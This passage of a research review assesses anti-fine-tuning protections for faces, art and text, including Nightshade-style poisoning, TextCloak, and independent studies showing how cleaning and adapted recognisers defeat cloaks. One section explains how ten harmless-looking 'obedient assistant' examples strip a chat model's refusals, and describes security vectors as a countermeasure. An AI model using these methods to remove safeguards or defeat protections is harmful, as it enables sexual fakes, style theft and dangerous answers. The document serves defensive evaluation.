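Ordinary file compression was a bigger problem, removing most of the protection for the person in the picture. After JPEG compression at quality 50, only 11% of generated pictures lacked a face, and similarity rose back to 0.56. Face quality also nearly returned to normal, at 0.70 compared with 0.73 without protection. Le and colleagues still describe the defence as reasonably robust, because a general measure of picture quality remained poor.

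### Older photographs and other people's photographs

Since someone making fakes needs only a handful of pictures of one person, that person may be able to protect them all. But a set that small is also easy to fill with older photographs or ones that friends have posted. Le and colleagues kept the training set at four photographs and replaced protected ones with clean ones:

| Protected photos | Clean photos | Generated pictures without a detectable face | Similarity to the person |
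|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 29% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 3 | 8% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 4 | 7% | 0.63 |

Two uncloaked photographs undid most of the protection, and three undid nearly all of it. Almost everyone already has that many photographs online. Le and colleagues suggest that social networks could cloak every picture by default, with support from lawmakers. This would protect photographs that friends post, but not copies that strangers have already saved.

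Face recognition is even more sensitive to leaks. Fawkes's protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a person's photographs were uncloaked. The Fawkes paper proposes a decoy account, which the user opens under another name and fills with pictures whose features resemble those of her real ones. A recogniser trained on both accounts may then assign her true face to the other name. In tests, protection stayed above 87% with up to 31% of her photographs uncloaked, provided she knew which network the company training the recogniser used. A decoy might work against a company that collects millions of faces automatically, but it is of little use against someone who chooses four pictures of her by hand.

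Glaze appears far less sensitive to the share of images cloaked. With only a quarter of an artist's work cloaked, 87.2% of judges still called the protection successful. Shan and colleagues explain that a recogniser must output one name, so a small shift may change nothing, whereas any shift in how a generator represents a style produces a visible blend of two styles. That can't be the whole explanation, because Anti-DreamBooth also targets a generator and almost stopped working at the same ratio. The standard of success probably matters too, since an artist notices a slightly wrong brushstroke, while a fake portrait only has to look like the victim.

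These tests also assume that the trainer mixes clean and cloaked pictures without knowing which is which. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) found that Glaze and Nightshade leave regular patterns that follow the contents of the picture and that software can consistently detect. Using both tools on one picture made detection easier. A trainer with such software and four clean photographs can discard the cloaked pictures.

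### Nightshade and the poisoning of a whole concept

The tools above protect one person or artist from a small fine-tune. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) instead targeted large general models. They wanted a word such as "dog" to produce cats for every user, so that companies would have a reason not to collect pictures without permission.

Few of the hundreds of millions of training pictures concern any one word, so a poisoner has to outweigh only the pictures for the chosen word and closely related words. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the nouns each appear with under 0.04% of the images.

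To make a model draw cats when prompted for dogs, Nightshade selects photographs whose captions are strongly associated with dogs. It then uses an open-weight image generator to produce typical cats, and alters each photograph so that the features a model computes from it match those of one of the cats. People still see a dog with a correct caption. The poisoned pictures reinforce each other because they all push the model toward the same change, while the effects of ordinary dog pictures vary and partly cancel out.

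Nightshade needed about 100 poisoned examples to work well, compared with 500 to 1,000 for putting dog captions on cat pictures. The researchers tested it on 121 objects and styles, using one small model trained from scratch and three existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), that they updated with 100,000 new pictures each. They counted the attack as successful when an automatic classifier or human raters found that a generated picture did not show the requested concept. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded for more than 84% of pictures. When the surrogate differed from the trainer's model, it succeeded for between 72% and 90%. Poisoning "dog" also damaged pictures for related words such as "puppy" and "husky", so rewording the prompt did not avoid the damage.

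Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each also damaged SDXL's output on unrelated prompts. Its scores for picture quality and prompt matching came close to those of random noise. But the test used 25,000 poisoned pictures alongside 100,000 clean ones, a share nobody could expect to reach in a real collection. For a single concept, the model trained from scratch needed poison equal to about 2% of the related clean pictures. If that ratio holds at full scale, a word with 240,000 pictures would need 4,800 poisoned ones, far more than the 100 in the headline result. A large group of artists could still produce that many.

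Nightshade is poorly suited to stopping malicious fine-tuning. Someone making fakes of a particular woman starts with a generator that already works and fine-tunes it on a few photographs of her. Poison that spoils the next version of the generator doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, and it also harms honest users of the new version.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later research has mostly returned to small fine-tunes. The alteration in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) targets a compressed internal layer of the generator, and it outperformed earlier methods on faces and art. *DLADiff* (2025) points out that most protections only target fine-tuning, and adds a second layer of protection against newer tools that copy a person without any training.

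The strongest published results against fine-tuning come from Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*. Their protective diffusion model (PDM) also offers an explanation for the mixed record of earlier methods. Let $r_p$ be the error in the surrogate's noise prediction on a protected picture. Anti-DreamBooth makes $r_p$ larger but lets it point in a different direction for each photograph, so the fine-tuned model has no consistent mistake to learn. Other methods pull the prediction towards a fixed target, but the usual formula for this also rewards smaller errors, which helps the trainer. PDM instead minimises

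$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{\langle r_p,\,r_t\rangle}{\|r_t\|},$$

where $r_t$ is the surrogate's average error on one chosen target picture. This rewards any growth of the error in the direction of $r_t$ and ignores everything else, so all the protected photographs teach the same mistake.

Park and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing objectives under otherwise equal conditions. Their score multiplies similarity to the real person by the share of pictures with a detectable face, so a lower score means better protection. The score was 0.406 without protection. Raising the error in no particular direction produced the largest errors but lowered the score only to 0.346, while pushing the error along $r_t$ lowered it to 0.069. A consistent pattern did far more damage than a strong but irregular one, as with the planted shortcuts in unlearnable examples.

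In the main comparison, researchers protected four photographs of each of 20 people and trained LoRAs on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Without protection, the score was 0.443. Anti-DreamBooth reduced it to 0.311, the best of the nine earlier methods to 0.151, and PDM to 0.061. Because PDM uses a network trained once in advance, it produces each cloak in about a second, compared with a minute and a half for Anti-DreamBooth.

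Anti-DreamBooth did much worse in this test than in its makers' LoRA test. Only 5% of generated pictures had no detectable face, compared with 64% in theirs. The tests used different versions of Stable Diffusion, though other differences in training may have mattered more. Either way, a cloak's score seems to depend heavily on details the victim can't control.

The choice of generator matters even more. On SDXL, all five earlier methods that Park and colleagues tried left the score slightly above the unprotected 0.662. PDM reduced it substantially, to 0.461, but that is still above the 0.406 measured for the same people on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without protection. SDXL dates from 2023 and remains a common base for LoRAs of celebrities. Park and colleagues leave open whether their approach can be made to work on newer designs.

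Averages also hide large differences between pictures. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, applied six methods at nine strengths to 300 artworks and trained a separate model on each protected picture. The same method at the same strength protected some artworks well and others hardly at all, and artworks that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. The study's pass mark was the point at which human raters found about half of the imitations unusable or no longer in the artist's style. When every artwork got the same setting, with a limit on the average visible change, 17.8% of all artworks and 48.4% of the hardest quarter fell below that mark.

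Their tool, PATINA, makes a short trial cloak, predicts how well each method would protect that artwork, and picks the weakest one that should work. This cut failures to 3.8% overall and 3.0% in the hardest quarter, without making the changes to the images more visible on average. PATINA can also warn an artist that nothing is likely to work. This may be its most useful feature, because someone who wrongly believes a picture is safe may post more freely. Kang and colleagues studied only art, so nobody knows whether some faces are similarly hard to protect. They also leave open whether the pattern holds for Flux and Qwen-Image, newer generators with a different internal design.

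### When the trainer is fixed in advance

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance which generator the trainer would use, how many steps and what prompt to train with, and whether to process the pictures first. This is sometimes realistic. Le and colleagues argue that most people keep the default settings of published code, and a hobbyist following a tutorial probably does. The makers' results are reasonable evidence of what would happen on that person's first attempt.

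These tests provide little evidence about a trainer's second attempt, when the trainer can compress the photographs, look for older ones or switch generators. The experiments test such changes one at a time, but the trainer can try several and keep whichever works best. Park and colleagues report that PDM's score on ten people rises from 0.070 to 0.123 after JPEG compression and 0.176 after halving the picture's size, which is still good protection. The score rises to 0.411 when another image model cleans up the photographs by adding noise and upscaling, practically the same as the 0.408 for unprotected photographs given the same treatment. A trainer who tries all three can therefore choose the cleanup and remove nearly all of PDM's protection.

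Makers of cloaking tools sometimes test countermeasures. Glaze kept a success rate above 85% against every countermeasure its makers tried, including added noise, compression and special training. But the makers chose which countermeasures to test, and outsiders, including Hönig and colleagues and the developers of the removal tool LightShed, later found more effective ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude in their survey that researchers have tested most protective alterations only against trainers who don't adapt or who adapt weakly.

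Tests also cannot show how well a cloak will work against future generators. Anti-DreamBooth appeared in March 2023, when Stable Diffusion was the only large open-weight generator, and SDXL followed that July. Judging by the 2026 results, photographs cloaked with Anti-DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost their protection within four months.

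## Laboratory tests of unlearnable images and text

Unlearnable examples are meant to stop a model from learning the whole task that the data teaches, whereas a cloak protects one face or one style. If this worked for a collection of phishing emails or laboratory protocols, someone who trained a model on it would gain little. The experiments have used harmless data, first small pictures of animals and vehicles and later film reviews and exam questions.

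### Error-minimising noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues started this line of work in 2021 with their loss-lowering noise. To adjust a picture $x'$ with label $y$, their program repeats the step

$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x'_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f'(x'_t),y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$ shows how the loss of the surrogate $f'$ would change with each colour value. The program moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the total change within the budget. The noise can be different for each picture or the same for a whole class. Shared noise is quicker to make and works better, but it is easier to detect.

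Adding individual noise to every training picture in CIFAR-10 cut accuracy on clean pictures from about 95% to about 20%, as it did in the later test by Fowl and colleagues. Shared noise cut it to 16.4%. Three other network designs scored between 19% and 29% when trained with individual noise. A network trained with only the bird pictures altered misclassified birds but recognised the other nine classes as usual.

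Some countermeasures already worked in this first paper. Randomly varying the pictures during training, a standard technique, raised accuracy to 58.5% at best, and adversarial training raised it to about 79%.

In a test on faces, the researchers protected the photographs of 50 people in a collection of more than 10,000 people. The trained network named those 50 correctly in only 16% of clean photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. Yet it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned from the unprotected photographs how faces differ in general. This ability fell almost to chance only when the researchers protected the entire collection. This limit matters more for fine-tuning, because pretrained models already have such general features.

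### Planted words

A program can alter an image slightly by changing its colour values by 3%, but to alter text it has to insert, replace or rephrase words, which readers may notice.

Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, present a simple method called RegText. It plants words that seem to reveal the label of a text, such as "positive" for a film review. To find suitable words, it gives each word $w$ a score for each label $y$:

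$$\log_2\frac{p(w,y)^k}{p(w)\,p(y)}-\lambda\log_2(1+F_w).$$

The first term is high for words that occur mostly with one label, and setting $k=3$ keeps it from favouring words that occur only once. The second term penalises words with a high count $F_w$. "The" scores low on the first term. "Good" scores high on the first term, but it is common and expresses an actual opinion. The name of a director whose films get good reviews is rarer and scores high on both. RegText inserts the highest-scoring words at random places in texts with the matching label. It needs no surrogate model and very little computation.

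The method left five of the six language models worse at classifying film reviews than before training. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classified 91.6% of reviews correctly without training, 97.8% after training on clean reviews and 87.5% after training on altered ones. The training loss still fell normally, so the trainer would have seen no warning until they tested the model on clean reviews.

RegText's choice of words accounts for only part of its effect. In a mixed set of classification tasks, training on clean data raised the score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B by 31.3 points. Inserting random words reduced this gain to 20.3 points, and inserting RegText's words reduced it to 12.5. The reduction from random words was therefore more than half as large as the reduction from RegText's words. On Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model, it was about 30% as large.

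RegText also needs a small set of labels, because each word it plants works by signalling one of them. Solutions to maths problems and answers to chemistry questions have no such labels. When Zhao, Ma and colleagues tried RegText on six question-answering, maths and programming tasks, it lowered the average score by only 1.8 points.

### A rewriter that learns from simulated fine-tuning

TextCloak, which Zhao, Ma and colleagues published in July 2026, does not need labels. It trains a language model to rewrite questions so that another model learns badly from them. The answers and any multiple-choice options stay the same.

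In each round, the rewriter produces four versions of a small batch of questions. For each version, a copy of the surrogate, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, takes one LoRA training step and then attempts a few clean questions, usually eight. The version earns the reward

$$r=\mathcal{L}_{\text{eval}}+\min(S_{\text{sem}}-0.9,\,0)+\min(S_{\text{nat}}-0.9,\,0).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{eval}}$ is the surrogate's loss on the clean questions, so versions that do more damage get a higher reward. $S_{\text{sem}}$ measures how close the rewritten text is in meaning to the original, and $S_{\text{nat}}$ measures whether it reads as naturally. Either score reduces the reward only if it drops below 0.9. The rewriter then becomes more likely to produce versions like those that scored above the average of the four. Training the rewriter takes 1.5 to 20 hours on one high-end processor, after which it rewrites an example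 in under two seconds.

TextCloak's changes can be slight. In one maths problem, it inserted the phrase "After locating the other endpoint". Three people and three language models rated samples for usefulness on a three-point scale, giving the rewritten questions 2.91 and the originals 2.99.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 1,200 examples from each dataset, or 100 for the programming set HumanEval:

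| Dataset | Before training | After clean training | After training on TextCloak's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| RACE (reading) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
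| Average | 58.3% | 69.4% | 51.7% |

Training on the protected text produces scores that average 17.7 points lower than training on clean text, while none of the earlier methods lowered them by as much as 3 points. ARC-Challenge and MedQA account for three quarters of the total drop, and the other four datasets average a drop of 6.5 points. On MATH, the trainer still got most of the benefit of clean text, since the protected text raised the score by 13.8 points, compared with 17.8 for clean text.

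Qwen3-8B was also the surrogate, so the table shows what happens when the protector correctly guesses the trainer's model. The researchers tested eight other models, four on each dataset, and the fall ranged from 1.3 to 46.9 points. It averaged about 15 points for models outside the Qwen family, so a good deal of the effect transfers.

The dilution results are the most surprising. When only a fifth of the training examples came from TextCloak and the rest were clean questions from a similar dataset, accuracy still fell from 91.2% to 40.8% on ARC-Challenge and from 62.7% to 32.0% on MedQA. Using clean questions from the same dataset instead did not help much, with accuracy at 49.2% on ARC-Challenge and 31.3% on MedQA. With unlearnable pictures, one-fifth clean data was enough to restore most of the accuracy. Zhao, Ma and colleagues attribute the result to the strength of the patterns that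 the rewriter discovers, but they don't identify what the models learn from them. If other researchers can reproduce the result, a protector could spoil a dataset while controlling only a small part of it, which no method for pictures has come close to doing.

The researchers also tested several ways a trainer might respond. Full fine-tuning recovered more than methods that use less compute. The researchers suggest that the extra capacity helps the model adapt to the altered text. Converting the text to lower case, removing punctuation and paraphrasing all left much of the protection in place. Adversarial training weakened the protection most.

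### What the low scores measure

If a model scores lower after training on the protected text than it did before, the text may have damaged what the model already knew. The lower score can also come from right answers in the wrong form, such as an explanation where the scoring program accepts only a letter.

Some of the scores suggest that this happened. Before any training, Microsoft's Phi-4 got 18.6% on ARC-Challenge and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got 21.6%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, and both models can handle school science, so the scoring probably missed many correct answers. Clean training raised Phi-4 to 64.9%, but training on TextCloak's text left it at 19.0%. The model may simply not have learned the expected form of answer.

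A version of TextCloak trained without the penalties for changed meaning and unnatural wording produced rewrites with almost no resemblance to the original questions (a similarity of 0.12, where identical texts score 1). Qwen3-8B still reached 89.6% on ARC-Challenge after training on them, close to the 91.9% from clean text. It could hardly have learned much science from such questions. Most of the benefit of this fine-tune seems to have come from practice in giving answers, and the loss under TextCloak may be partly a loss of that practice. A malicious user who reads the answers wouldn't mind an unusual format. Having people grade the answers for content would show how much knowledge the models lost.

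The comparison with random tokens is also unfavorable to TextCloak in some cases. Adding five random tokens to the end of each question cut Qwen3-14B's score on MMLU-Pro from 55.6% to 12.3%, while TextCloak cut it to 16.5%. Random tokens also lowered scores more than TextCloak with Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge and, very slightly, with Phi-4 on MedQA. TextCloak was stronger in most of the 24 combinations of other models and datasets, but these cases show how fragile some of the fine-tunes were.

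The HumanEval results are weak evidence either way. The researchers ran the 32 test problems three times, so TextCloak's 72.9% and the 74.0% for random tokens differ by one solved problem in 96 attempts.

### Pictures with text

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and reply in words. Protecting only the picture or only the question leaves the other for the model to learn from, so *To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) alters both. Its method, MMGuard, adds faint loss-lowering noise to the picture and inserts a few trigger words into the question. It also trains these alterations to draw the model's attention, the weights the model uses to combine different parts of its input when it produces each word.

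A theorem describes this last step. Let $\eta$ be the remaining gap between the attention pattern that the protector wants, with all attention on the planted marks, and the trained model's actual pattern on protected data. Clean data has no planted marks, so the model has to direct its attention elsewhere, and the pattern shifts by at least

$$1-\sqrt{\eta/2}$$

on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\eta=0.02$, the shift is at least 0.9. The theorem doesn't show that the answers get worse, and it assumes a small $\eta$ in the trainer's model, which the protector can check only on a surrogate.

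MMGuard worked best when the trainer used the surrogate model, where it often removed most of the benefit of training. On five other models, accuracy was mostly only 2 to 8 points lower than after clean training. Meta's Llama-3.2-11B, for instance, answered 14.5% of questions about text in photographs before training, 82.0% after clean training and 76.0% after training on one version of MMGuard's data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues point out that such models can use knowledge from pretraining to get around the planted marks. Cleaning both the picture and the question reduced the gap to under 4 points.

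Raters also found the protected text less natural, scoring it 2.00 out of 3, down from 2.86 without protection, and found the questions somewhat harder to answer. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off between hiding an alteration and making it strong as one of the field's main unsolved problems.

Yi, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel*, got much stronger results by changing the captions instead of the pictures. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight vision-language model, on captioned photographs of Donald Trump. To protect the photographs, they had a language model rewrite the captions to mention Joe Biden and omit Trump. After fine-tuning on 20 or more protected photographs, LLaVA never identified Trump in 200 test pictures. It identified him 96.5% of the time after training on 20 unprotected photographs,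 and between 83% and 90% of the time when the photographs had pixel noise from older methods. In tests with other celebrities, the method reduced recognition to zero for 10 of 11 pairs of names.

This amounts to changing the label. When the captions mentioned both men, the model still recognised Trump 91% of the time. The experiment did not include captions that name nobody as a control, so it is hard to know how much the false name contributes. The method could work against a company that collects pictures and captions automatically, but someone making sexual fakes of a particular woman already knows who she is and can write their own captions.

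### Blocking a task and blocking the removal of refusals

RegText, TextCloak and MMGuard are all designed to stop a model from improving at a task, but removing refusals does not require the model to improve at anything.

Suppose a chat model can correctly answer 80% of dangerous questions on a subject but complies with only 1% of requests. It then gives a useful harmful answer $0.80\times0.01=0.8\%$ of the time. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95% without teaching the model anything new, the figure rises to 76%. Data that only prevents the model from learning more about the subject would not reduce that figure.

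TextCloak's best results are somewhat encouraging because they suggest that poisoned data might reduce existing ability. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B lost about half of the score it had before training. If a poisoned set of harmful questions had the same effect, and the loss wasn't just a matter of format, the 76% in the example would fall to about 36%. The model would be far less dependable, but still about 45 times as harmful as the original. The trainer could also undo the damage by going back to the original weights and using other examples.

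Alternatively, a protector could try to keep compliance low by adding a mark to the poisoned examples, so that the model learns to comply only when the mark is present and refuses ordinary questions. As with unlearnable images, this works only if the mark is absent later. But a person who removes a chat model's refusals usually writes the later questions too, and can copy the wording of the training examples, including the mark, which would make the model comply.

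An attacker can also easily replace the poisoned examples, even with ones that are not harmful themselves. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples in which the model takes on the role of an absolutely obedient assistant. None of the examples contained anything illegal or immoral. Across three sets of harmful requests, the share of answers that an automatic judge rated as harmful as possible rose from 0% to 60%. Ten openly harmful examples raised it only to 23%. The model's score on a broad knowledge test barely changed, from 45.8% to 45.7%. No protector can poison every request for obedience, and a filter that looks for dangerous content would let these examples through.

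*CTRAP* (2025) reports that unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge from a model before release, does not protect adequately against harmful fine-tuning, and warns that malicious users can exploit a model's general abilities.

Unlearnable text therefore has the best chance of working where a model lacks the knowledge and good data is scarce, as with some specialised technical subjects. Even there, the existing tests leave out an important kind of text, the scientific article. TextCloak alters questions and leaves the answers alone, which suits exam collections, online forums and course material. Because articles are not divided into questions and answers, a model that trains on them learns to predict every word, including the altered ones, and the protector cannot separate the text that misleads the model from the text it should reproduce. O'Brien and colleagues used documents of this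 kind when they tried to teach their models about biological threats.

### Security vectors

Zhou, Lu and colleagues applied the idea behind unlearnable examples to harmful behaviour, but altered the model instead of the data. They trained a LoRA on 100 harmful examples and called its parameters "security vectors". With these vectors switched on, the model readily answers harmful questions. The operator keeps them on but frozen while training the main weights on a customer's data, then switches them off.

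If $\theta$ stands for the main weights and $\theta_s$ for the vectors, each training step changes the main weights by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(X;\theta,\theta_s),Y\big),$$

where $\eta$ is now the step size, $X$ a request and $Y$ the answer in the customer's data. Suppose that the safe model gives the next word of a harmful answer a probability of 1%. With the usual loss, the push towards that word is proportional to one minus the probability, or 0.99. If the vectors raise the probability to 98%, the push drops to 0.02, about a fiftieth. The main weights have little reason to change, because the vectors already supply the harmful answer. On harmless examples the vectors make little difference, so the model learns from them as usual.

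In tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples normally raised the rate of maximally harmful answers to 55%, but with the vectors the rate stayed at 0%. It also stayed at 0% after fine-tuning on the ten obedience examples. A model trained with the vectors on a mix of harmful examples and a harmless new task learned the task completely and remained safe. The protection weakened when training used steps five times as large as those used to make the vectors, but new vectors made with the larger steps restored it.

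The method works only when the defender controls the training. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can attach the vectors to every job and remove them before returning the model. OpenAI could have used them this way against the twenty-cent attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran on its own service. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can train without them. Publishing the vectors alongside the weights would make misuse easier, since a user who left them switched on would have a model that answers harmful questions without any fine-tuning.

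## Independent re-tests with a trainer who works around the protection

The makers of a protection have to guess what a trainer will try. Outside researchers start from the finished tool and look for anything that defeats it, which is much closer to a real trainer's position. They also have an incentive to find failures, because a broken tool makes a more striking paper than a sound one. But a trainer can copy any workaround they demonstrate, so their results set an upper limit on how much protection the tool can offer against someone who keeps trying.

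### Recognisers that catch up with the cloak

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues re-tested Fawkes and a similar tool called LowKey on about 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, they cloaked every training photograph of one celebrity at the strongest setting, then counted how often a recogniser failed to name that person in uncloaked photographs. The cloaks worked fairly well against a standard recogniser called WebFace, which misidentified protected people in 55% to 77% of the photographs, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

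Switching to a different recogniser was enough to get past most of these cloaks. The original Fawkes, downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021, substantially raised the error rate only for WebFace, the network used to design its cloaks. An updated Fawkes, released that month, worked every time against its own new surrogate and also worked against several older networks, but it failed against MagFace, a recogniser published a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, after the researchers had fine-tuned CLIP on faces. OpenAI released CLIP the same month LowKey appeared.

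Updating Fawkes did not help people who had already posted pictures. The new cloak had fooled one recogniser every time, but that recogniser's error rate was only 6% when half of a person's photographs carried the old cloak and half carried the new one.

Instead of waiting for a better recogniser, a trainer can use the protection tool to train one that resists it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran other people's photographs through Fawkes and LowKey, then fine-tuned a recogniser on both versions to give similar features to cloaked and clean pictures of the same person. Its error rate for protected people was then no higher than for anyone else. They also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. It detected 99.8% of the cloaked pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. Neither method required the tool's source code or any clean photographs of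 the victim. The researchers suggest that adding a secret random element for each user might stop a trainer from learning to recognise the cloak. No existing tool had one, and it would not help against future recognisers.

A hardened recogniser is often slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures, so a company might not adopt one if few people use cloaks. The researchers avoided this loss of accuracy by consulting the hardened recogniser only when the main one was unsure. The combination resisted the cloaks and was at least as accurate as the main recogniser alone.

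A trainer can get around cloaking even more simply by using older, uncloaked photographs. One uncloaked photograph among a person's cloaked ones was enough to defeat the tools. A company could also train only on photographs posted before the first cloaking tools appeared, because a recogniser trained on pictures of someone aged 20 can still identify that person at 30. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people who want protection from face recognition need laws rather than better cloaks.

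These results apply only partly to sexual fakes. A recogniser has to pick the right name from a list, while a generator has to reproduce the face, so a cloak might spoil a generator's pictures even if it fails against a recogniser. But a maker of fakes can wait for better models at least as easily as a face-recognition company can, by saving a woman's cloaked portraits and trying them again on each new generator.

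### IMPRESS and the reply from Glaze's makers

The dispute over cloaks for artists began with IMPRESS, a cleaning method that Cao and colleagues published in 2023. Generators such as Stable Diffusion compress a picture before working on it and expand it again afterwards, and this round trip changes a cloaked picture more than a clean one. IMPRESS therefore makes small adjustments to the cloaked picture until the round trip leaves it nearly unchanged, on the assumption that the cloak is then gone.

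Glaze's makers, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), ran the IMPRESS code and published their objections in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. They point out that the original tests used famous painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the generator had already learned. When they tried IMPRESS on work by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, the imitations had obvious flaws. IMPRESS also did poorly on two historical painters with smooth, realistic styles.

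They also object to the measure of success. An automatic classifier checked whether each imitation belonged to the right genre, so a very bad imitation of a cubist picture could still count as a success. The Glaze team had used the same kind of measure and dropped it in October 2023. Finally, IMPRESS blurred pictures that had no cloak, which matters to a trainer who can't tell which pictures are protected.

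The reply shows sample pictures from four artists and no ratings, so it is weak evidence that Glaze withstands cleaning in general, but it is convincing criticism of the IMPRESS tests. A fair test would need living artists and human judges, which the next test had.

### The human comparison

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist, another cloaking tool for art. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the face-recognition study. They protected 18 pictures by each of five historical and five contemporary artists, using the strongest settings, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them without any countermeasure and with four workarounds: adding faint random noise, cleaning the pictures with another image generator, adding noise and then enlarging them with an upscaling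 model, and an improved version of IMPRESS.

For each of ten prompts, five online workers compared two imitations of the same artist, one from a model trained on the artist's protected art and one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected art. Some workers chose the higher-quality picture, and others chose the one closer to the artist's style. The success rate is the share of votes for the imitation made from protected art. At 50%, the workers could not tell which model had trained on protected art, so the protection had achieved nothing. A rate near 0% would mean the protection almost always spoiled the imitation.

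Averaged over the ten artists and both questions, the results were:

| Tool | No workaround | Noise and upscaling | Best of the four workarounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 17% | 45% | 55% |
| Glaze | 27% | 41% | 54% |
| Mist | 14% | 44% | 58% |

Noise and upscaling worked best, with a median success rate above 40% for each tool. Each average comes from 500 votes per question, which gives a margin of error of at least four points. Most of the gap to 50% is therefore probably real. The cloaks still made the imitations slightly worse after cleaning, but a customer would rarely notice.

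In the last column, the forger gets four attempts and keeps the best, while the model trained on clean art gets one. If all five pictures were equally good and everyone agreed on how to rank them, the best of the four would win 80% of the time, so 50% is the wrong benchmark. Rates of 54% to 58% therefore fit the other results, in which each workaround alone falls a little short. They are still the relevant figures for an artist, because a forger can try several methods.

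Hönig and colleagues found that Glaze often failed even when they did nothing to get around it. Workers preferred the imitation made from protected art in 27% of comparisons, whereas the researchers say Glaze's own results imply a rate of at most 10%. The cause seems to be a small difference in the training programs. The researchers used a popular ready-made program. The Glaze team shared the program from its own tests, which imitated artists noticeably worse even from unprotected pictures, perhaps because it ran on Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of the version 2.1 named in the Glaze paper. A forger could have picked the better program by chance, without knowing about Glaze.

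The study also answers the objection about little-known artists. Noise and upscaling succeeded 43.5% of the time for the contemporary artists and 42.2% for the historical ones. The rate varied far more between individual artists. With Glaze, it was 21% for one contemporary artist and 56% for another. Some of the apparent protection went to the artists who needed it least, because the workarounds did worst where the generator could not imitate the artist well even from clean pictures.

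Shan and colleagues had argued in their reply to IMPRESS that ordinary online workers often lack the expertise to judge an imitation. Hönig and colleagues would have preferred artists as judges, but most of those they approached were reluctant to take part in a study that might expose flaws in the tools. They argue that ordinary people's opinions matter too, because they buy art. That is reasonable when the harm is lost customers, but the original Glaze survey was better suited to testing whether an artist would recognise the result as a violation of their style.

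The Anti-DreamBooth result is indirect evidence about fakes of real people, because Hönig and colleagues tested the tool, which its makers built for portraits, on artworks. Park and colleagues got a consistent result in their own test of PDM, where a similar clean-up removed almost all of the protection from photographs of faces.

### Glaze 2.1 and the tools that learned to remove it

Glaze and Mist both received updates while Hönig and colleagues were finishing their study. The researchers tested Glaze 2.0 and the second version of Mist on pictures by one artist who had agreed to take part. The new versions left more visible marks than the old ones, but noise and upscaling still removed them.

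The researchers told the makers about their findings before publication, and the Glaze team responded with version 2.1, designed to resist these workarounds. *GLEAN* (Kim and Woo, 2024) reports that the team also objected that adding noise to clean a picture destroys some of its detail, so the forger loses quality. The objection has some merit, but the comparisons account for it because workers chose between finished imitations. The update could not protect pictures that artists had already posted with older versions.

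Later workarounds avoided the problem by learning what Glaze does to a picture. Kim and Woo ran 120,000 AI-generated pictures through several versions of Glaze and trained a small network to predict the cloak from the cloaked picture, so that it could subtract the cloak without adding noise. Twenty volunteers then chose between imitations of three historical artists. Averaged over the artists, 45% of choices went to imitations from models trained on the originals, 40% to those from models trained on cleaned pictures, and 15% to those from models trained on cloaked pictures. This was a small test on famous artists, open to the same objection as the IMPRESS tests. The network also sometimes removed wrinkles and brushwork along with the cloak.

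*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) took the same idea much further. The method learns from publicly available examples what known protections typically look like. It then checks whether a picture carries one, reconstructs the alteration and subtracts it. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster studies, reports that LightShed detected Nightshade-protected pictures with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the protection.

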